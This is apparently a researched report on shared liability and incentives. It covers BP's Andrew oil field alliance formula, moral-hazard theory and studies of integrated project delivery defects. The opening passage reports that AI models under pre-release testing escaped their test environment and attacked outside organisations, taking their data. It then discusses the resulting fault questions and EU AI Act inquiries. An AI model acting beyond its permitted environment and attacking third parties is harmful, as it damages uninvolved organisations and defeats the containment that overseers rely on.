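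Irregular assured readers that it had no evidence of a breach of "a customer's systems". Its customers are the AI companies, so the statement did not cover the data of the organisations that the models had attacked. Woodward thought the statement was probably true as Irregular meant it, but that its placement could mislead readers.

Anthropic and Irregular may excuse each other for a misunderstanding, but they cannot do so on behalf of a company that lost data. That company may need to prove who was at fault before it can recover compensation, and the evidence is in logs that the two firms control. A review that avoids assigning fault could leave the company with less evidence. METR's investigation may help, because Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and to let employees share confidential information. Neither Irregular nor its customers have said publicly whether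 they informed regulators, or whether any of the affected organisations is considering legal action.

### The European Commission's inquiries

A regulator can act even if no victim sues. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that develops one of the most powerful models must assess the dangers the model creates and take steps to limit them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating Anthropic over the Irregular tests and OpenAI over Hugging Face.

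*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered were not enough. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, did not name the companies but said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

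The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open them in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' strongest defence may be the Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that it covers tests of this kind, so the Commission has no power over the incidents. Bloomberg's sources countered that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act also excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase seems to refer to planned trials, and Anthropic's tests reached the real world by accident. If the lawyers are right, the Act would not regulate a model being tested before release with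 its safeguards off, though it would regulate the same model on sale with them on.

The reported requests went to the companies that develop the models. Anthropic may therefore have to answer to the Commission for an environment that Irregular built, whatever the two firms agreed. A fine would not compensate the organisations the models attacked, which would still have to bring their own claims.

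## BP's Andrew oil field: how shared gains and losses are calculated

BP and seven contractors brought Andrew, an oil field in the British North Sea, into production in June 1996, six months early and far below budget. Their alliance became the model for many later ones. *Project Alliancing* (Sakal, 2005) traces the alliances that Australia's public sector uses for complex works back to BP in the North Sea. Andrew's formula for sharing gains and losses was simple enough to work through by hand, which makes it a good example of the incentives such sharing gives firms.

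### A field too expensive to develop

BP discovered the Andrew field in 1974 but for almost 20 years could not find an affordable way to develop it. The oil lay in a thin layer and was hard to extract. By the early 1990s, BP estimated that development would cost £450 million if it hired contractors in the usual way, too much for a field of about 120 million barrels. Horizontal drilling helped, because ten horizontal wells could replace 18 conventional ones. But *Collective effort drives down cost of shelved Andrew development* (Backman, 1996) reports that better drilling would not have been enough on its own.

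BP decided that the rest of the saving had to come from how it dealt with contractors. Its deputy project manager, Paul Bibby, told Knott (1996, *BP sharpening focus on improved shareholder value, efficiency*) that in the past BP wanted low costs, while contractors earned more by working more hours. BP also used to keep its cost estimates secret from them. This time it asked contractors how to align the two sides' interests, and the engineering company Brown & Root proposed that BP and its contractors share any savings or overruns.

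Ash Bakshi, Brown & Root's deputy project manager on Andrew, devised the formula. According to his *Alliance changes economics of Andrew Field development* (1995), BP chose Brown & Root based on its response to ten conditions for the project's success, without comparing prices. The two companies then chose the other six contractors partly on commercial terms. The law firm CMS's *Origins of Alliancing* (2005) describes all seven as chosen for their attitude rather than their cost, which seems too simple.

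All the firms signed one alliance agreement, which set out their shares and created a board on which each had an equal vote. Each contractor also had a conventional works contract with BP that specified its tasks and how BP would pay for them. The last column of the table shows each firm's share of the project's eventual saving of £83 million.

| Party | Main task | Share of gain or loss | Share of the £83m saving |
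|---|---|---|---|
| BP and its licence partners | Owners | 46% | £38.2m |
| Brown & Root | Design and project management | 22% | £18.3m |
| Trafalgar House | Building the deck | 12% | £10.0m |
| Saipem | Installing the platform | 6% | £5.0m |
| Highland Fabricators | Building the steel legs | 6% | £5.0m |
| Allseas | Laying pipelines | 4% | £3.3m |
| Santa Fe | Drilling | 3% | £2.5m |
| Emtunga | Living quarters | 1% | £0.8m |

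Bibby explained that the firms with the most influence over the result took the largest shares. Highland Fabricators belonged to Brown & Root, so that group held more than half of the contractors' 54 per cent. Santa Fe, with 3 per cent, worried about accepting a share of the losses "without total control over the final outcome". *How to measure and develop collaborative relationships*, a guide from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, lists Andrew's division of gain and pain as "not equitable" in hindsight, but does not say who lost out.

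### What the platform cost and what BP paid

The contractors helped write the cost estimate, and the partners agreed on a target of £373 million. Bakshi writes that this took two months once everyone had joined in October 1993, while Backman reports that the team needed six months to accept the figure. BP's board approved the project in February 1994. The target covered everything needed to start production, including later design changes, which often lead to claims for extra payment in an ordinary contract.

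The final cost was £290 million. Knott and Backman both give this figure along with the target and the original estimate, and all three are the figures BP gave out at the time. Oil & Gas Journal's *Downstream aims to cut 'unnecessary' costs* (1996) explains that the owners also owed the contractors 54 per cent of the £83 million saving, or about £45 million. The owners therefore paid roughly £335 million in total, still £115 million less than BP's original estimate.

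Some of the savings have an obvious cause. North Sea decks usually left the yard about 97 per cent complete, and another contractor finished them at sea, where work is much more expensive. Trafalgar House completed the Andrew deck on land, so connecting it offshore took seven days and cost £7 million instead of the budgeted £27 million. The steel legs and their foundations cost £24.2 million against a budget of £33 million, partly because Brown & Root redesigned them to need fewer piles. These two items account for about a third of the £83 million.

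The contractors made no claims for extra payment, despite significant changes during the work. This is encouraging, but it was an easy test of the contract because every firm was on course for a bonus and so had little reason to dispute payment.

### Was the target too easy?

When the project finished, Bibby said that the £373 million target now looked like "an easy one after all". The contractors stood to gain from a higher target. If *T* is the target and *A* is the actual cost, the owners paid *A* + 0.54(*T* − *A*), so every extra £1 million in the target earned the contractors £540,000 for no extra work. CMS reports that the team lowered its own target to £320 million within three months of starting, but the bonus still depended on the original £373 million. If BP had insisted on £320 million from the start and the final cost had been the same, it would have paid about £29 million less.

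However, the contractors' behaviour suggests that the target was not soft. They argued at length about protection against losses, and one of Trafalgar House's managers told Backman it was "not an easy total". A target can also look easy afterwards because the contract worked. For example, the budget for the offshore work allowed ten hours of labour per tonne and the team needed 45 minutes, which could reflect excellent performance, a generous allowance or both.

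Falling prices are another possible explanation. By late January 1994 the price of oil had dropped from $18 to $12 a barrel, and oil companies that are cutting their spending can usually get better prices from suppliers. The alliance paid 17 per cent less for manufactured equipment. Bakshi credits simpler paperwork, looser specifications and trust in suppliers. But a weak market could have produced part of the discount, and under the formula the contractors would have kept 54 per cent of it.

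Costs were also falling elsewhere. The industry had a campaign to cut the cost of developing fields by 30 per cent, and Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching the World* credits Andrew with leading it. *Contractor incentives, drilling review trim 27% off Britannia cost* (Beckman, 1995) reported that Britannia, another large field, might come in £500 million below its original figure. But Britannia also used contractor incentives, so comparing it with Andrew cannot separate the effect of the market from the effect of the contract.

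Clair, a later BP field, is a more useful comparison because it was not an alliance. The National Audit Office's *Case studies* reports that British contractors had been unable to cut the cost of its platform below £300 million, and that BP then aimed for about £200 million by borrowing simple designs from the Gulf of Mexico. The Clair team copied Andrew's collaborative habits but planned this saving without Andrew's formula for sharing losses.

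The original £450 million is the least reliable of the three figures because it was BP's estimate for a project that nobody built. Bakshi attributes most of the reduction from £450 million to £373 million to fewer BP staff and fewer handovers between firms, and only a small part to new design. However, Bakshi worked for the contractor with the largest share. The alliance probably saved money, mainly by bringing builders into the design and finishing the deck on land, but the full £160 million between the first estimate and the final cost is too much to credit to the contract.

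### Savings that removed safeguards

Under a formula based on cost, a saving counts the same whether it comes from cutting waste or cutting a precaution. The legs of an offshore platform usually contain watertight partitions, which stop water from spreading and overloading the crane if one section is damaged during installation. Saipem and its partners left the partitions out. Bakshi calls designing for such damage "traditional good-practice" but notes that the change also let the team use fewer valves and move hydraulic lines inside the legs, where they were less exposed. Saipem operated the crane, so it had good reason to take the danger seriously, and the installation went well.

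The alliance also kept inspection of suppliers to a minimum, and BP had no inspector living at the yard that built the legs. These may all have been sensible decisions. But cancelling an inspection reduced the project's cost immediately, while a defect that appeared years later would not have counted against the target, which covered only the cost of starting production. Backman gives the field's expected life as 17 years, and Offshore Engineer's *BP Hires Decommissioning Crew for North Sea Field* (2025) reports that BP awarded the contract to dismantle it only in September 2025. The 1996 articles appeared far too early to show whether the savings had caused any defects.

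### Three layers of payment

Later alliances replaced Andrew's mixture of works contracts with a standard method of payment. PCI Group's *Alliance Framework* (2023), written for the Canadian province of British Columbia, divides payment into three layers.

The owner first reimburses the direct cost of the work: wages, materials, subcontractors and the project's own offices. This includes the cost of mistakes and rework. A firm that pours a faulty foundation is therefore reimbursed for both the first attempt and the repair, but the extra cost reduces the gain that everyone shares.

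The next layer is a fee that covers profit and general overheads, such as the firm's head office. The owner may pay it as a fixed sum or as a percentage of direct costs. A percentage is simpler, but the fee then rises with costs, which slightly weakens the firm's incentive to save.

The last layer is the share of gain or loss. Owners and contractors usually split the difference between target and actual cost equally, and many alliances add payments for results such as safety. PCI Group recommends dividing the contractors' half in proportion to their fees, so that a good or bad result affects each firm's profit to the same degree. On Andrew, each firm's share instead depended on its influence over the result.

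Even with open books, the owner has to decide which costs it should reimburse. The Commonwealth of Australia's *National Alliance Contracting Guidelines* (2015) tell public owners to hire an auditor and to define in advance what counts as a project cost. They mention alliances that charged the public for boats and cars given as prizes to staff with good ideas. They also warn that an auditor normally checks whether a firm spent the money, and that the owner must find out for itself whether the expense was justified.

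### A worked example

Suppose the owner and contractors agree on a £100 million target for direct costs and a fixed fee of £5 million. They split any difference between actual direct costs and the target 50:50, but the contractors cannot lose more than their fee.

| Actual cost | Fee | Contractors' gain or loss | Owner pays in total | Contractors keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 | +5 | 100 | 10 |
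| 100 | 5 | 0 | 105 | 5 |
| 110 | 5 | −5 | 110 | 0 |
| 115 | 5 | −5 | 115 | 0 |

The amounts in the last column have to cover the contractors' overheads as well as their profit. If the work costs 90, the contractors keep half of the 10 saved, which doubles their income from the project. If it costs 115, half of the overrun would be 7.5, but the cap limits their share to 5 and the owner bears the other 10. Without the cap, the owner would pay 112.5 and the contractors would be 2.5 out of pocket.

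In general, the contractors' gain is *s*(*T* − *A*), where *s* is their combined share. A negative result is a loss, which is capped at the fee. With a 50:50 split, they reach the cap when the overrun is twice the fee, which in this example means a cost of 110.

### What happens beyond the cap

Suppose the project is heading for a cost of 105 and a contractor thinks of a way to save 4. The saving would cut the contractors' loss from 2.5 to 0.5, so they have a good reason to try it. If the project is heading for 115, the owner needs their help more, but they have no financial incentive to try the same idea. It would save the owner 4 and the contractors nothing, because they lose their whole fee at both 111 and 115.

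Near the cap, the contractors may also prefer to gamble. For example, a project may be heading for 110 when somebody proposes a new method that is equally likely to save 10 or cost an extra 10. The contractors keep 5 if it works and are no worse off if it fails, so they gain 2.5 on average. The owner pays 105 or 120 instead of 110, so it loses 2.5 on average.

PCI Group sees the cap more favourably. Contractors who know they will always recover their direct costs have no reason to withdraw staff from a project in trouble. They should also be more willing to try valuable new ideas if a failure cannot ruin them. The Australian guidelines accept that contractors may build less of a safety margin into the target if there is a cap, but advise owners not to grant a cap automatically and to consider limiting the contractors' gains as well.

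The Andrew contract capped the contractors' losses at £27 million. Their 54 per cent share of any overrun would have reached that cap at an overrun of £50 million, or a total cost of £423 million. BP and its partners would have paid all costs beyond that, but they would still have paid less than the original estimate unless the total cost passed £477 million.

PCI Group calls the worst case rare. Ballard, Dilsworth and colleagues polled their own companies about their projects and found that 4 of 26 completed IPD projects had missed their target and left the firms with no profit. The clients paid less than 8 per cent above the target and reported no loss of quality. So contractors do not necessarily stop trying once their profit is gone, although this is weak evidence because it covers only four projects and comes from companies that took part in them.

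### Why a partner might still not take care

Even below the cap, a partner receives only part of what its efforts save. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) proved that this problem affects any team that can observe only its total output and divides all of it among its members. However the shares are set, not every member will put in the efficient amount of work.

Border's lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) explain the proof. For the team as a whole, a member should work harder as long as the extra output is worth more than the extra effort. The member will choose to do so only if it receives the full value of that extra output, but the team cannot pay the same pound to every member. More complicated formulas do not help, because when output falls short, nobody knows who slacked, and the team has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them. In a team of eight similar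 members, the cuts would have to total about eight times the lost output, but a team that shares out exactly what it produces can cut total pay only by the amount lost.

The same reasoning applies to a single precaution on a construction project. Suppose a firm with share *s* can save the project an amount *B* through an effort that costs it *e*. If the effort does not appear in the accounts, nobody reimburses the firm for it. The firm receives *sB* and bears all of *e*, so it gains only if *sB* is greater than *e*, even though the project as a whole would benefit whenever *B* is greater than *e*.

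Now suppose the firm records the cost, *c*, and the owner reimburses it. The project's costs fall by *B* − *c*, and the firm gains *s*(*B* − *c*). However small its share, the firm gains exactly when the project does, which is when *B* is greater than *c*. This is the general form of the earlier example, in which four firms had no reason to build a safeguard against mistaken cancellations until they shared its cost.

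Santa Fe, for example, had a 3 per cent share. If one of its engineers saved the project £200,000 by giving it £10,000 worth of unpaid time, Santa Fe would receive only £6,000 and lose £4,000 overall. If it could charge the £10,000 to the project, it would gain 3 per cent of the £190,000 net saving, or £5,700. Open books therefore remove the temptation to leave to others any work that a firm can measure and charge for, such as an extra inspection or a test. The temptation remains for care that nobody measures, such as thinking hard about an odd reading or lending the project the firm's best engineer instead of an average one at the same hourly rate.

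This depends on the owner reimbursing the work. Saipem had a lump-sum contract on Andrew, so it would presumably have paid for any extra hours itself. Reimbursement also tempts firms to bill for unnecessary costs. If a firm with a 3 per cent share charges the project £100,000 for unneeded staff, its share of the gain falls by only £3,000, so the owner has to check that costs were necessary as well as real.

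In theory, a team can solve Holmström's problem by sometimes giving up money. Border describes a rule that pays each member a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short, so a member that slacks stands to lose its whole bonus. But somebody outside the team has to keep the money after a failure, and one small mistake could cost every firm its bonus. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen 1987) shows that such rules do not generally work if the members dislike risk. A "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone except one member after a bad result, can work in more cases. The contractors insisted on a £27 million cap, so they would have been very unlikely to sign either kind of contract.

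### Few partners, watchful partners and future work

Free-riding is less serious in a small group, because each member has a larger share. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) finds that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones, and reports that American employment data fit this prediction. PCI Group expects an alliance to include the owner and one to a handful of other firms.

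Unequal shares can help too. Brown & Root, with a 22 per cent share, gained from any unrecorded effort that saved the project at least 4.6 times what it cost. For Emtunga, with 1 per cent, the saving had to be more than 100 times the cost. This was sensible if careful design mattered far more to the project than careful work on the living quarters, but it gave the smaller firms very little financial reason to look for faults in anyone's work, including their own.

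Partners who work side by side can also watch each other. On Andrew, the drilling crew reviewed the design of the rig it would operate, and the yard that built the legs advised on which designs would be cheapest. Team meetings ended with clear decisions about who would do what. *Moral hazard*, another set of lecture notes, points out that if team members can see each other's effort, an employer can base their pay on what they report. Rauh (2018) adds that an employer can catch people who slack by checking each person's output, but will also punish people who were merely unlucky.

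Alliances do not use this information to set pay, since every firm's gain depends on the joint result. A careless firm faces awkward questions from its partners and perhaps a request to replace its staff. Monitoring a partner's work also takes effort, and a firm that catches a mistake receives only its own share of the saving. The owner helps by reimbursing the recorded time staff spend in joint reviews, but it cannot pay for how carefully they review.

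The prospect of more work with the same client may matter more than any of this. If careful work on one project adds *r* to a firm's expected profit from later ones, the firm will make the unrecorded effort when *sB* + *r* exceeds *e*. For a firm like Santa Fe, *r* could easily be much larger than *sB*. Santa Fe joined BP's next alliance, which drilled and managed Andrew's wells. Brown & Root and the yard that built Andrew's legs were in the alliance for ETAP, a much larger group of BP fields developed between 1995 and 1998.

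The prospect of future work encourages care, though, only if the client can tell which firms were careful. A late delivery or a badly fitting part is obvious at once, but a latent defect may not appear until the firm responsible has already won its next contract. And a firm that does not expect to work for the client again has no *r* to lose.

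## American hospitals and laboratories: integrated project delivery and defects

The figures from the Andrew oil field cover cost but not later defects. American hospitals and university laboratories provide better evidence on defects. Since the 2000s, some of their owners have used integrated project delivery (IPD), a North American approach similar to the alliance, and researchers have compared defects in IPD buildings with defects in buildings delivered under other contracts.

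### Sutter Health and the standard forms

Sutter Health, a non-profit hospital group based in Sacramento, began expanding across California after the Northridge earthquake of 1994. Sutter aimed to build $5.5 billion worth of property by 2012, according to Sajip (2020) in *Risk Profiles in Integrated Project Delivery Agreements*. Sutter wanted to use Toyota's waste-cutting methods but had no contract that suited them, so the lawyer William Lichtig wrote one, the Integrated Form of Agreement.

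Two standard forms followed. ConsensusDocs, a coalition of 40 construction industry bodies, drew on Sutter's agreement for its ConsensusDocs 300, which it published in 2007 and updated in 2016. The American Institute of Architects (AIA) published C191 in 2009. In Sajip's survey, C191 accounted for 83 per cent of the agreements respondents had used, though only 34 of the 103 professionals approached replied, and some answered only part of the survey.

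Under C191, the architect and contractor work at cost and earn profit by meeting agreed goals and finishing below the target cost. According to the AIA's commentary on the form (AIA, 2009), if the team misses a goal, nobody receives the payment for it, whoever was at fault. Decisions must be unanimous, as in the alliances Jones describes, but the owner can break a deadlock with a directive, which the others must follow even while they dispute it.

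ConsensusDocs (2016) warns in its guidebook that signing a collaborative contract is unlikely to improve firms' results unless they also make a sustained effort to change how they work.

### What the parties waive

AIA's *Standard Form Multi-Party Agreement for Integrated Project Delivery* (2009) begins its no-blame clause with a promise to waive "all claims against each other". Seven kinds of claim survive:

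- claims for wilful misconduct
- claims under an express warranty
- claims against the owner for money due under the agreement
- claims under an express promise to indemnify another party
- claims for failing to buy the required insurance
- claims that the required insurance would pay, up to the amount available
- claims for damages arising from liens and similar demands that outsiders file against the project

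Suppose a new hospital's roof leaks and the water closes an operating theatre. The hospital can still enforce any warranty on the roof, but it cannot recover income lost while the theatre was closed. The parties waive all claims for such knock-on losses in a separate waiver, and the seven exceptions do not apply to it. If a piece of wet ceiling injures a patient, she can still sue. A party must then cover the others' costs to the extent that its negligence caused the injury, but normally only up to its insurance limit.

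The exception for insured losses is wider than it looks because C191 initially requires the architect to carry professional liability insurance, so the owner may still be able to claim for a negligent design. These policies generally pay only when the architect was at fault, so the parties may end up arguing about blame after all.

In *Negotiating an Integrated Project Delivery Agreement*, Ashcraft (2010) calls the Australian alliance's near-total ban on claims "blissfully simple" but a poor fit with American risk management. One compromise he describes waives claims about cost and delay but keeps claims about how the building performs, such as whether the roof leaks. Another waives claims that arise before completion and keeps later ones, which mostly concern defective work. An American firm may therefore still be liable for defects even when it is not liable for delay or extra cost.

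The number of firms the waiver covers also varies. Ashcraft explains in *Integrated Project Delivery Agreement* that some contracts include only the owner, designer and builder, while others include every key firm. He recommends elsewhere that firms responsible for at least half of the construction cost share the risk, through either the main contract or matching subcontracts.

Ashcraft supports waiving claims mainly because it encourages people to communicate. Many American states let people sue for financial losses they suffer by relying on careless information. An engineer who shows the ventilation contractor a half-finished drawing therefore risks being sued, and it is safer to wait until the drawing is complete. Ashcraft also expects waivers to encourage new ideas and to stop each firm from adding its own safety margin to the price. This is plausible, but his evidence on creativity comes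 from research into how companies manage their teams, and it does not cover defects on building sites.

### When a firm should admit a mistake

A contract that holds firms liable for defects after completion can give them a strong reason to reveal those defects earlier. Suppose a firm bears 10 per cent of any cost overrun and discovers that a pipe joint it installed will cost $100,000 to replace. If it reports the defect during construction and the owner reimburses the repair, as in an alliance, the firm loses $10,000 of profit. If it keeps quiet and the joint fails under warranty, it pays the whole $100,000. The firm therefore expects to save money by keeping quiet only if it thinks the chance of having to pay later is below 10 per cent.

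Under a lump-sum contract, the firm would pay $100,000 for the repair at either time, so it would gain by keeping quiet whenever there was any chance that nobody would notice. This leaves out reputation and the extra cost of late repairs, both of which favour speaking up under either contract.

In general, a firm that bears a share *s* of the overrun does better to reveal its mistake if the chance of paying for it later is greater than *s*. A small share therefore makes it cheaper for a firm to admit its own mistakes, but gives it little reason to look for other firms' mistakes. The incentive to admit a mistake is weakest when it may stay hidden for decades, because the firm may never have to pay for it.

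### Thirty-five projects compared

El Asmar, Hanna and Loh (2013), in *Quantifying Performance for the Integrated Project Delivery System*, asked firms that had completed IPD projects to identify them and to suggest others of similar type, size and location that had used a different kind of contract. This gave them a sample of 12 IPD projects and 23 others, finished between 2005 and 2012. About half were healthcare buildings and a quarter were university research laboratories. The projects cost from $5 million to around $400 million.

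The data came from the builders, who answered a 13-page questionnaire in interviews. Collecting the 304 variables for a single project could take two days. El Asmar and colleagues then compared the two groups on 31 performance measures. The table gives the results most relevant to faults and safety.

| Measure | What it covers | IPD compared with other projects | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency issues | Problems during construction, such as failed inspections | Median of 0.2 per $1m, against 1.4 | 0.001 |
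| Punch-list items | Unfinished or unsatisfactory work when the building is nearly complete | Median of 8.98 per $1m, against 32.39 | 0.013 |
| Punch-list cost | The cost of putting those items right | Lower | 0.003 |
| Warranty costs | Repairs in the first year of use | Lower | 0.040 |
| Latent defects | Repairs after the first year | No significant difference | 0.442 |
| Rework | Work that the builders had to do again | No significant difference | 0.173 |
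| Lost-time injuries | Injuries that kept somebody off work, per $1m | Short of significance | 0.083 |
| Recordable injuries | Injuries that employers must record under federal rules | No significant difference | 0.491 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the two kinds of project really performed alike. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

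The differences in the first two rows are large. A $50 million hospital with the median rates would have about 10 deficiency issues under IPD and 70 under another contract, and about 450 punch-list items instead of 1,620. But the true differences could be much smaller or larger. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in punch-list items runs from about 3 to 48 per million dollars.

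IPD did significantly better on 14 of the 31 measures. IPD teams took a median of one week to approve changes, compared with four weeks on the other projects. Their builders sent designers 1.81 formal requests for information per million dollars, compared with 9.61 on the other projects (one sentence in the paper swaps these figures). Design problems led to fewer changes, and the buildings went from first design to occupation faster. The builders' overhead and profit were also higher, typically 5 to 10 per cent compared with less than 5 per cent on the other projects. Neither cost per square foot nor cost growth differed significantly, so the owners do not seem to have paid extra for the better results.

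### Could chance explain the results?

El Asmar and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the direction the researchers expect. They justified this by citing earlier studies in which more collaborative methods had done better. But the one earlier statistical study of IPD had found no difference, so two-sided tests would have been safer. These would double each p-value, leaving eight of the 14 results significant and a ninth borderline. The results for deficiency issues and punch-list items would still be significant, at 0.002 and 0.026, but the result for warranty costs would not, at 0.080.

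Testing 31 measures also produces false positives. If IPD made no difference, one or two measures would probably have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Fourteen did, so even though many of the measures overlap, chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. It could easily explain one of the weaker results.

El Asmar and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 31, giving about 0.0016. Only three of the published results meet it: the time to approve changes, the number of requests for information and the number of deficiency issues. If the tests were also two-sided, the last two would be borderline. This correction is harsh when measures overlap, but it gives a reason to trust the result on deficiency issues more than the one on warranty costs.

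No correction can fix the way the projects were chosen. El Asmar and colleagues tried to include every available IPD project, but the companies chose the comparison projects. A builder that hopes to win more IPD work may remember a troubled ordinary project more readily than a smooth one. On the other hand, both groups came from the same companies, so it is less likely that the IPD projects simply had better builders.

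The projects that used integrated project delivery (IPD) may still have had better clients. Ashcraft writes that IPD needs a "sophisticated and capable client" with staff who can take part in daily decisions. A hospital group like that might have fewer defects under any contract.

### Fewer faults or fewer records of them

Even if the counts are accurate, a project with fewer recorded faults may have had fewer faults, or its team may just have written fewer of them down. Under an ordinary contract, a builder who finds a clash between two drawings has reason to send the architect a formal question, partly to support a later claim for extra payment. Under IPD, builders have little scope for such claims, and the architect may be working in the same room. They can solve the problem with a quick sketch, in which case it is never counted.

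El Asmar and colleagues checked this possibility for requests for information by asking about informal alternatives, such as phone calls and emails, and found no significant difference between the groups. This is some reassurance, although people are unlikely to keep a complete log of phone calls. They reported no similar check for deficiency issues. These include both failed inspections, which an outside inspector may record, and problems that a friendly team could settle quietly.

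Poor record-keeping is less likely to explain the lower punch-list cost, because somebody has to pay for the repairs. Perhaps the IPD teams made about as many mistakes as the others but corrected more of them before handover. That would fit the lack of a clear difference in rework, and we would expect it from the pipe joint example. But rework figures are also biased, because a lump-sum builder absorbs the cost of its mistakes and may not track them carefully, whereas an IPD builder needs to record them to be reimbursed.

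Latent defects should be a better check, because hospital staff will notice a pipe that leaks in the third year regardless of how the builders kept their records. If IPD teams had made fewer mistakes or caught more of them, fewer defects should have surfaced later. The p-value of 0.442 is no evidence that this happened, since a value close to 0.5 in a one-sided test means that the two groups looked nearly the same.

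The study was too small to settle the matter, though. With 12 projects in one group and 23 in the other, a standard test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The scale for latent defects was also coarse. It grouped all costs above zero and up to 0.5 per cent of the construction cost, so a $50 million hospital with $5,000 of repairs would score the same as one with $240,000.

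Defects also had little time to appear. The newest buildings opened in 2012, the year El Asmar and colleagues submitted their paper, so they were probably still in their first year of use. Some serious faults in the older buildings may not have shown up yet either. The builders who supplied the figures may never have heard about a leak that the hospital's own maintenance staff repaired.

The safety results are weaker still. None of the 35 projects had a death. The near-significant result for lost-time injuries appeared only when El Asmar and colleagues divided injuries by project cost. They found no significant difference when they divided by hours worked, which is the usual method but left them with fewer projects. Injury counts also depend on whether workers and employers report injuries.

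### Fewer lawsuits

No IPD project in the sample had a legal claim, compared with three of the 23 other projects. This difference could easily be due to chance, because all three claims would fall among the non-IPD projects about 27 per cent of the time even if the contract had no effect. A no-blame clause also removes most of the grounds for a claim, so a project can have many defects and no legal claims.

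Disagreements still occur under IPD. Of the 18 people who answered Sajip's question about disputes, 15 had experienced at least one on an IPD project, and defective design was among the three most common causes. The teams settled most of the disputes through internal discussion, and none went to court. Ashcraft reports only one formal dispute on the more than 150 projects he has structured.

Settling disputes privately saves money but leaves others little to learn from. Two lawyers Sajip interviewed said the standard contracts were largely untested in court, and noted that negotiation, mediation and arbitration are confidential. It is therefore hard to know how far the waivers would protect a firm after a serious failure.

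### Other comparisons and surveys

Later studies have covered more projects, but Ashcraft's summaries of them contain little about defects. Before El Asmar's study, Cho and Ballard (2011) compared only the time and cost savings of 49 projects and found no significant difference between IPD projects and the rest. El Asmar and colleagues suggest that owners may have spent their savings on a better building, in which case the savings would not show up in such a comparison.

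Ibrahim and Hanna (2019) used data from 109 projects to compare IPD with each of three other methods. Design-bid-build is the traditional sequence. In design-build, the owner hires one organisation to design and build. In construction management at risk, the owner usually brings in a builder during the design to advise on cost and methods. IPD did significantly better than design-bid-build on eight measures, but better than each of the other methods on only two. A 2020 paper by Ibrahim, Hanna and Kievit, also covering 109 projects, found that IPD beat design-bid-build on all 12 measures and each of the other methods on two.

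Kelly and Ilozor (2020) found no difference between IPD and either design-build or construction management at risk at the usual significance threshold. At a looser threshold, IPD had less cost growth than design-bid-build and than construction management with a guaranteed maximum price. Nearly all their projects came from a single contractor, which makes the groups more alike but the results harder to apply elsewhere. According to Ashcraft, no study has found IPD significantly worse on any measure. Hanna took part in several of the studies favourable to IPD, and some of these may share projects, so they are probably weaker evidence than their number suggests.

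People who have worked on IPD projects view the method much more favourably than these statistics would suggest. Ashcraft's own survey received 81 responses about 55 projects. Respondents reported the change in the firms' pooled profit for 36 projects. It increased on 31 of them, by an average of 29 per cent, fell on three and was lost entirely on two. Of the 81 respondents, 76 said they would use IPD for a similar project.

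Ashcraft drafts such contracts for a living, and he found respondents through his law firm's clients, LinkedIn and organisations that promote IPD. He acknowledges that the sample is not random and could lean towards successes. The profit figures have the same weakness as those from Andrew, because a generous target makes any team look good. To address this, Ashcraft asked whether the targets had been accurate, and the average answer was close to "correct", but many respondents had a stake in the result. The profit pool also mainly measures cost, and a building can finish below its target cost and still have faults in the walls.

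An earlier University of Minnesota survey, sponsored by an alliance of companies formed to promote IPD, had similar results. According to ENR, a construction trade magazine, the survey reached 108 people from 59 projects. About 90 per cent of them thought IPD had given better overall value than other methods, and about 10 per cent thought the value was worse. Some dissatisfied respondents complained that one firm's poor performance had disrupted the whole team, a natural risk when each firm's profit depends on the others.

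### Early involvement or the waiver?

These studies compare whole packages of practices. An IPD project may have a shared contract, pooled profit, a liability waiver, early advice from builders, a common office and shared 3D models, and any of these could reduce defects. El Asmar and colleagues defined IPD by its multiparty contract and the very early involvement of the main firms, so a project could count as IPD without a waiver. The Minnesota survey did not cover waivers.

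The lawyers Sajip interviewed said the standard forms always need changes, so the forms don't show what the parties signed. To isolate the effect of the waiver, researchers would have to read the signed contracts and compare IPD projects with strong waivers to those with weak ones or none. They would also need to follow the buildings long enough to count latent defects.

Comparisons with design-build offer rough evidence that IPD's advantage does not come mostly from shared liability. Design-build brings designers and builders together early without making the owner and all the main firms share one pool of profit, so if shared liability were the main cause, IPD should beat design-build by nearly as much as it beats the traditional method, design-bid-build. In 2016, El Asmar, Hanna and Loh combined 23 criteria into a single score, which averaged −0.66 for design-bid-build, −0.03 for construction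 management at risk, 0.25 for design-build and 0.53 for IPD. Design-build therefore covered about three-quarters of the distance between design-bid-build and IPD. The exact fraction depends on how they weighted the criteria, and owners may choose design-build for simpler buildings.

Other evidence supports this. Ashcraft favours waivers but calls early involvement the most important element of IPD. El Asmar (2012), in *Modeling and Benchmarking Performance for the Integrated Project Delivery (IPD) System*, lists features that improve performance, including financial incentives, 3D modelling, avoiding lump-sum payment and involving firms at unusual stages. The list does not include waivers, and El Asmar notes that most of these features would also work under other contracts. In a case study that Ashcraft cites, an IPD building cost about 12 per cent less than a comparable design-build one,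 and the team attributed the saving to working in one place and using 3D models extensively.

This would be convenient for AI suppliers, because a model provider, a tool provider and a deployer could examine one another's designs before launch without agreeing to share every later loss. They would still need a reason to spend time on these reviews. In an IPD project, pooled profit gives firms that reason.

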